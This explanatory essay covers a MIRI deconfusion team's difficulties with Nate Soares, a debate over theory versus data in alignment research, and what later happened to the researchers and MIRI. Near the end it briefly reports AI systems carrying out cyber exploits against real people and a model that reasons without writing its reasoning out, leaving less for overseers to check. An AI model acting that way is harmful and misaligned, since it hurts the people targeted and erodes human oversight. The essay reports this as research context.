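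Soares said that the conversation with Turner had frustrated him, but that with Hebbar's team he had felt despair. He thought an onlooker would have seen him looking sad and pained with the team, talking quietly, struggling for words, and using annoying parables as if he didn't expect any of it to work. He could not recall getting frustrated with them in the way Turner and Brown described, and he took this as evidence that he had improved. His description closely fits Kwa's complaints about distress and odd analogies, but it fits less well with Barnett's memory of rants and cutting feedback.

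### The handbook and the warnings

After the conversation with Turner, Soares began turning a private list of his flaws into a handbook on communicating with him. He was still drafting it at the end of November 2022 and finished around 22 February 2023. It covers twelve ways his conversations go wrong, including condescension, dismissal, lashing out and tunnel vision, and offers other ways of talking that people can ask for.

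Some commenters praised the effort, while others doubted that the handbook described what people had experienced. A team member first remembered Soares sending it to them, then corrected this to say that someone who knew Soares had sent it after the team asked for tips on communicating with him. The team member still found him difficult to work with after reading it. Soares noticed that nobody asked for one of the alternatives, and came to think that the handbook mattered less than he had hoped. But people who are afraid to disagree with a mentor may also be afraid to ask him to talk differently. Soares had more success with a friend's suggestion to lie on the floor while the other person stood.

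Turner's main complaint was that Soares had not adequately warned his new collaborators. In an email after their conversation, Soares had written that he should obviously give his list of warnings to anyone who wanted to discuss alignment ideas with him. Turner first wrote in the thread that Soares had then warned none of his new collaborators, but corrected this after learning that Soares had probably warned Hebbar on a long walk. Hebbar only vaguely remembered the warning and deferred to Soares. Turner thought a warning Hebbar could barely remember was not enough.

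Soares had assumed that Hebbar would warn the people he hired, but never asked him to or checked. He agreed that it would have been better to tell them himself. But he doubted that warnings do much in practice and was not yet convinced that he owed people one. Barnett, who became fully aware of the problem only in December 2022, would have found a warning useful but doubted that it would have changed anyone's decision to join. Another commenter thought the demand was one-sided, because nobody expects people who police others' tone to warn that they might silence someone.

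Some people worked with Soares without much trouble. Gillen said that Soares had explained his style in advance and was about as respectful as Kwa by Gillen's own somewhat idiosyncratic standards. A commenter who had talked to a range of current and former MIRI employees reported that a non-trivial fraction of them had basically fine interactions with Soares.

Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, later announced changes. Soares was not directly managing anyone, and new researchers would by default report to her and not need to deal with him. Anyone who wanted him as a manager would first read accounts like those in the thread, talk to people who had worked with him, and get the handbook. They would then have a trial period and could switch managers if it went badly. MIRI would also draft a communications policy for all staff, though she acknowledged it would probably be vague. Thiergart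 wrote that Soares's exceptional skills did not excuse his behaviour, but also that he cares deeply about his colleagues and can make unique contributions. A group like Hebbar's could still choose to learn from him, but its members would hear about the difficulties first.

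## Is research of this kind worth pursuing?

A gentler mentor and looser secrecy rules might have helped the team, but it would still have been doing deconfusion, and Kwa was a bit sceptical that the early stage of deconfusion is worth much investment. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, he said people could probably get better at it. He was more doubtful that a lack of it is what holds alignment research back, and a LessWrong user called aysja disagreed with him at length.

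### Getting better at deconfusion

Kwa thought it reasonable that people could improve a lot, though he said there was "a kind of modesty argument" to overcome. Presumably he meant that if there were a reliable way to get much better, earlier researchers would have found it. He had not found one in his own year. The team had been practising on problems that were too hard by his rule that a learner should succeed at least half the time. He also felt they learned very little from the directions they dropped as intractable or irrelevant.

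Kwa came away believing that general research experience matters, which he had previously only heard from others. He advised anyone in a similar position to have a few years of it and to start with a better understanding of Soares's views than he'd had. Knowing another field well, such as microeconomics, might also help by bringing in new ideas.

Raemon wanted to design a curriculum for the deconfusion step, with faster, richer and less noisy feedback. This is hard because a researcher who feels less confused may have solved the puzzle or may just have stopped noticing it.

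Kwa's best evidence that the method can work came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley. Its researchers studied inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. Kwa had used this field as an example because its theorems rule out inferences that observers manage to make in practice. Someone who loses a chess game, for instance, may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have wanted to lose. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, told Kwa that people at CHAI had worked from this conflict between theory and practice in much the way Soares recommends. They then moved on fairly quickly to computer science theory and experiments, a stage Kwa's team never reached. Kwa did not know the details but guessed that CHAI's problem was simpler.

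He also said that inverse reinforcement learning "didn't go anywhere", which weakens the example. It suggests that a pair of conflicting intuitions can lead to problems that people know how to work on but that may not be worth solving.

The comment thread included a small example of deconfusion on a question with a checkable answer, which was why hydrogen rockets carry more hydrogen than their oxygen can burn. The extra hydrogen lowers the energy released per kilogram of propellant but gives more thrust for the propellant used. One commenter worked out that going from the chemically exact ratio of 8 parts oxygen to 1 of hydrogen by mass down to 4 to 1 reduces the energy by only about 10%. The exact ratio burns so hot that some of the water breaks apart, which wastes energy, and the commenter thought this was the main reason for the extra hydrogen. Another commenter gave more importance to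 the lighter exhaust, since lighter gas leaves the nozzle faster at a given temperature. When this person calculated the effect with an ideal nozzle and no water breaking apart, the advantage remained but was quite small. They did not fully settle how much each effect matters or find an intuitive explanation for the second, but they could test their guesses with a public NASA calculator. Kwa's team had no similar tool for its toy agents.

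### Theory against data

Kwa guessed that early confusion might be a bottleneck in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, but not in agent foundations. He thought agent foundations was progressing too slowly, and he doubted that its theory has to get far ahead of knowledge of machine learning for alignment to succeed. Even in interpretability, he suspected that researchers should focus on getting more data. He gave examples from neuroscience, relativity and the discovery of the structure of DNA, all of which aysja contested.

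Neuroscientists had told Kwa that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would revolutionise their field much more than a theoretical breakthrough. Interpretability researchers already have the equivalent, because they can read every number inside a network, so he thought they were only missing the software. aysja, who had studied neuroscience as an undergraduate and in graduate school, disagreed. Neuroscientists have collected finer and finer data for a hundred years, and many agree that they still understand very little. aysja had once tried to find out whether the human cortex runs much the same algorithm everywhere. The huge number of papers on its structure were close to useless for this question, because nobody knows how the structure relates to what the cortex computes. aysja argued that researchers need at least a rough theory to tell which facts to collect.

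Aysja's reading is more convincing because it relies on what earlier tools had done, while the neuroscientists were predicting what a tool they don't have would do for them. A better scanner might still help a great deal, but Kwa's comparison suggests that it would not be enough, since interpretability researchers already had full access to the networks they studied and were still confused.

Kwa brought up Yudkowsky's argument that Einstein cleverly discovered relativity from very limited data. He replied that it would have been easy to discover with more observations, such as the drift of clocks on GPS satellites, the bending of light by distant galaxies, and gravitational waves. aysja doubted this, because it is easy to underestimate how hard a new concept is to find once everyone has it. Darwin, for example, took more than a year to get from seeing that breeders change animals by selecting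 them to seeing that conditions in the wild do something similar.

Kwa tentatively conceded the point. He had assumed that the hard part of special relativity was finding the Lorentz transformations, the equations relating measurements made by observers in relative motion, and that GPS data would have made them obvious. But Lorentz worked on these equations between 1892 and 1904, and Einstein still had to develop the theory in 1905. Kwa also acknowledged that nobody would have built gravitational-wave detectors without relativity. Gravitational-wave data, which was supposed to make the theory easier to find, would therefore not have been available until after the theory was found.

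The DNA example came from a talk by David Bau, an interpretability researcher. In the 1940s and 1950s, many people tried to work out how life works from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-copying machine in a simulated grid world and reasoned that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but he got no further. Crick, Franklin and Watson found the structure of DNA using X-ray images of crystals. Kwa added that theory had not brought anyone close to designing bacteria whose descendants can live only on cellulose, so he doubted that theory would help much in designing an AI that will only ever want to make diamonds.

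aysja answered that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had predicted a basic feature of DNA in his book *What Is Life?*, published in 1944. He reasoned that a gene must be stable, like a crystal, but cannot just repeat one pattern, because it has to carry varied information. It should therefore be an "aperiodic crystal". aysja said this idea had guided Watson and Crick's search. Kwa accepted that the prediction mattered and said he must have forgotten that part of Bau's talk.

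Historians of science give a more mixed picture. *What Is Life?* (Nicholson, 2025), a study of Schrödinger's book, reports that Watson, Crick and Maurice Wilkins, who shared the Nobel Prize for the discovery, all acknowledged his influence. But much of their testimony is about why they took up the subject. Watson said that without the book he would have spent his life studying birds. Hargittai points out in *Aperiodic crystal* that chemists at the time thought DNA was uniformly repetitive. The idea of an aperiodic gene would therefore have seemed to rule DNA out. Evidence that DNA carries heredity came from an experiment by Oswald Avery and two associates, published in 1944, the same year as Schrödinger's book. Schrödinger expected further progress to come from experiments in biochemistry.

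A commenter also objected to the crystal argument itself, since DNA does not seem to be crystallised inside cells and so cannot need to be a crystal to be stable. Nicholson's account partly answers this objection. Schrödinger meant that genes are held together by the same kind of strong bonds that make a crystal solid, and DNA does have such bonds along its length. But he was mostly wrong about why genes last so long, because cells keep their genetic information accurate mainly by using proteins to find and correct errors. He was right about how genes store information, but experiments had to show which of his ideas were correct. The case supports using theory and experiment together more than it supports either Kwa's first position or aysja's.

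aysja also denied that biochemistry was much of a success story. Biologists still can't cure cancer or explain why a person's two arms grow to about the same length, and aysja blamed a lack of theory. Other sciences also looked messy before someone found the theory that tied them together, as with steam engines before thermodynamics. aysja admitted that the belief in deep principles behind intelligence was a hunch but thought the case for looking was strong.

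Kwa disagreed about cancer. He expected experiment and engineering to produce a cure without a unified theory, because biologists already know dozens of cancer-causing genes, of about seven types, and about as many ways that organisms defend themselves.

### Kwa's revised view

In the same reply, Kwa set out a new model in which researchers produce theory by investing in tools for collecting data, experiments or deconfusion, each with diminishing returns. Physics and biology both had an early phase in which a lack of theory held them back and deconfusion was valuable. Both fields have since matured, and their bottleneck is now experiment and engineering.

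Kwa found AI harder to place. People are still confused about basic concepts such as agency, which suggests that the field is young and deconfusion is valuable. But machine learning is also huge, and he thought deconfusion would have diminishing returns in a field that size, which would favour experiments and data. Engineers have achieved impressive things without much of the theory that deconfusion produces, and they might build AGI that way, though Kwa thought alignment would still need theory. Nobody knows whether intelligence is as complicated as cancer or has a simple explanation. He wasn't sure what to conclude.

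His point about the size of the field seems to favor deconfusion research. Returns to an activity fall as people do more of it, and most of the effort in machine learning has gone into experiments and engineering. So on his own model, deconfusion should still have easy discoveries left. Shlegeris's criticism that few easy discoveries were left for the team is a better reason for doubt.

### Why four people made different choices

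Raemon worried that people would look at theoretical alignment work, find it hopeless, and switch to machine learning research that mostly advances capabilities. Kwa replied that it is not crazy to give up on a problem that is too hard, and that people doing more capabilities-relevant work might think alignment is easier. He drew a diagram with capabilities progress on the horizontal axis, alignment progress on the vertical axis, and research plans as arrows. A long arrow represents a plan that greatly advances both alignment and capabilities, while a tiny arrow represents a plan with far fewer side effects. Horizontal lines mark how much alignment progress is enough, and the aim is to get above the right line before reaching AGI.

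As a made-up example, suppose AGI arrives at 10 units of capabilities, and an experimental plan adds one unit of capabilities and one of alignment each year. If alignment takes 5 units, the plan succeeds in five years, halfway to AGI. If alignment takes 20 units, the plan reaches AGI in ten years with only half the alignment it needs, and the people pursuing it have brought the disaster closer. A theoretical plan that adds a fifth of a unit of alignment a year would take 25 years in the easy case and 100 in the hard one, but it would barely bring AGI closer.

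The diagram leaves out everyone else's work on capabilities. If other people add one unit a year, AGI arrives within ten years whatever the theorists do. By then the theorists have 2 units of alignment, so they fail in both cases. To favour theory, one therefore has to believe both that alignment is hard and that either theory can go faster or people can slow everyone else down.

Barnett's position fits the diagram best. He thought the team's kind of work may be almost the only technical research that helps if MIRI's view of alignment is correct, and is worth much less otherwise. He had not yet decided what he believed. His other option was communications and politics, which would make sense if the technical problem was too hard even on MIRI's view. He was less pessimistic than Soares about persuading people, at least other alignment researchers.

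Gillen wanted to continue with the most conceptually confused problems, such as how to formalise abstractions, mostly because other people were neglecting them. He planned to practise first on similar but easier problems, which would also test whether he was good enough to keep going. One idea was to give a toy agent a goal that is difficult to observe, without secretly building the right concepts into it. Another was to study simple kinds of self-reference. He would judge when to stop mainly by whether he was still excited after arguing with people who disagreed. That is a weak safeguard against getting stuck forever on something intractable, a danger he named himself.

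Hebbar gave no general argument for his choice and simply carried on with the direction he had started in June.

Kwa was most excited about interpretability and about control, which aims to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He wanted problems that were tractable and "clean in a computer science way", and hoped to work up to mildly confused concepts such as whether a system's explanations are faithful. He was also looking for collaborators with more experience, such as a PhD or two papers at leading conferences. His choice depended more on whether he could make progress, and tell that he was making it, than on how hard he thought alignment was. He did not think it was easy, and he disagreed with Soares's claim that it is about as difficult as other scientific problems people have solved. Kwa thought the difficulty of problems roughly follows a power law, in which a few are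 enormously harder than the rest, so past successes are a poor guide to the next problem.

### What has happened since

In January 2024, Bourgon announced that MIRI would put policy and communication ahead of research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. It would continue some technical alignment research, but it had become more pessimistic that this work would succeed in time unless policy gave the field longer.

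Soares and Yudkowsky then made the case publicly in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. A year later, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's forum name) and Sabien (2026) reported in an anniversary post, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a member of Congress had held up the book in the chamber. One of Kwa's original hopes was that the team would write a clear account of Soares's views, and the book provided one for general readers.

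In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign about the risk of extinction, with plans for a film in cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the forum user rcc (2026) welcomed the investment but thought the film would convince few newcomers because it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone. Another user thought it was fine because many people already distrust AI companies.

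Agent foundations is therefore no longer a priority at the institute most closely associated with it, but Gillen is not the only person still doing this general kind of theory. In *My AGI safety research*, a yearly review, Byrnes (2026) describes his work on a danger he has been trying to address since 2019. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that an AI built on such an algorithm would be more powerful than language models. That is close to the question aysja could not answer from the data on brain structure.

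RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. It plans to define safety goals precisely, work out what is achievable under stated assumptions, and design systems whose guarantees people can analyse before use. Its researchers argue that testing can find failures but can't show that an important class of failures is absent. RESI's plan resembles deconfusion, but cryptographers have already turned vague ideas into usable definitions in their own field, so they have worked examples that Kwa's team lacked. It isn't yet clear whether their experience carries over to AI.

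Kwa's bet on interpretability has had mixed results. Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) reported in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that over the past year the team had shifted its priorities substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and seven coauthors describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where experiments show whether a method is working.

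This gives aysja some support, because both teams had the complete access that Kwa's neuroscientists wished for and still moved away from trying to explain everything. But Lindsey justified the change by the needs of present-day safety work, and neither team took up agent foundations instead. They looked for work that would produce results sooner or show more clearly whether it was succeeding, which is close to Kwa's reason for choosing interpretability. Anthropic's team now spends much of its effort investigating incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, often to learn what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The need for ways to look inside models is also growing. Lindsey wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves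 less for people to check.
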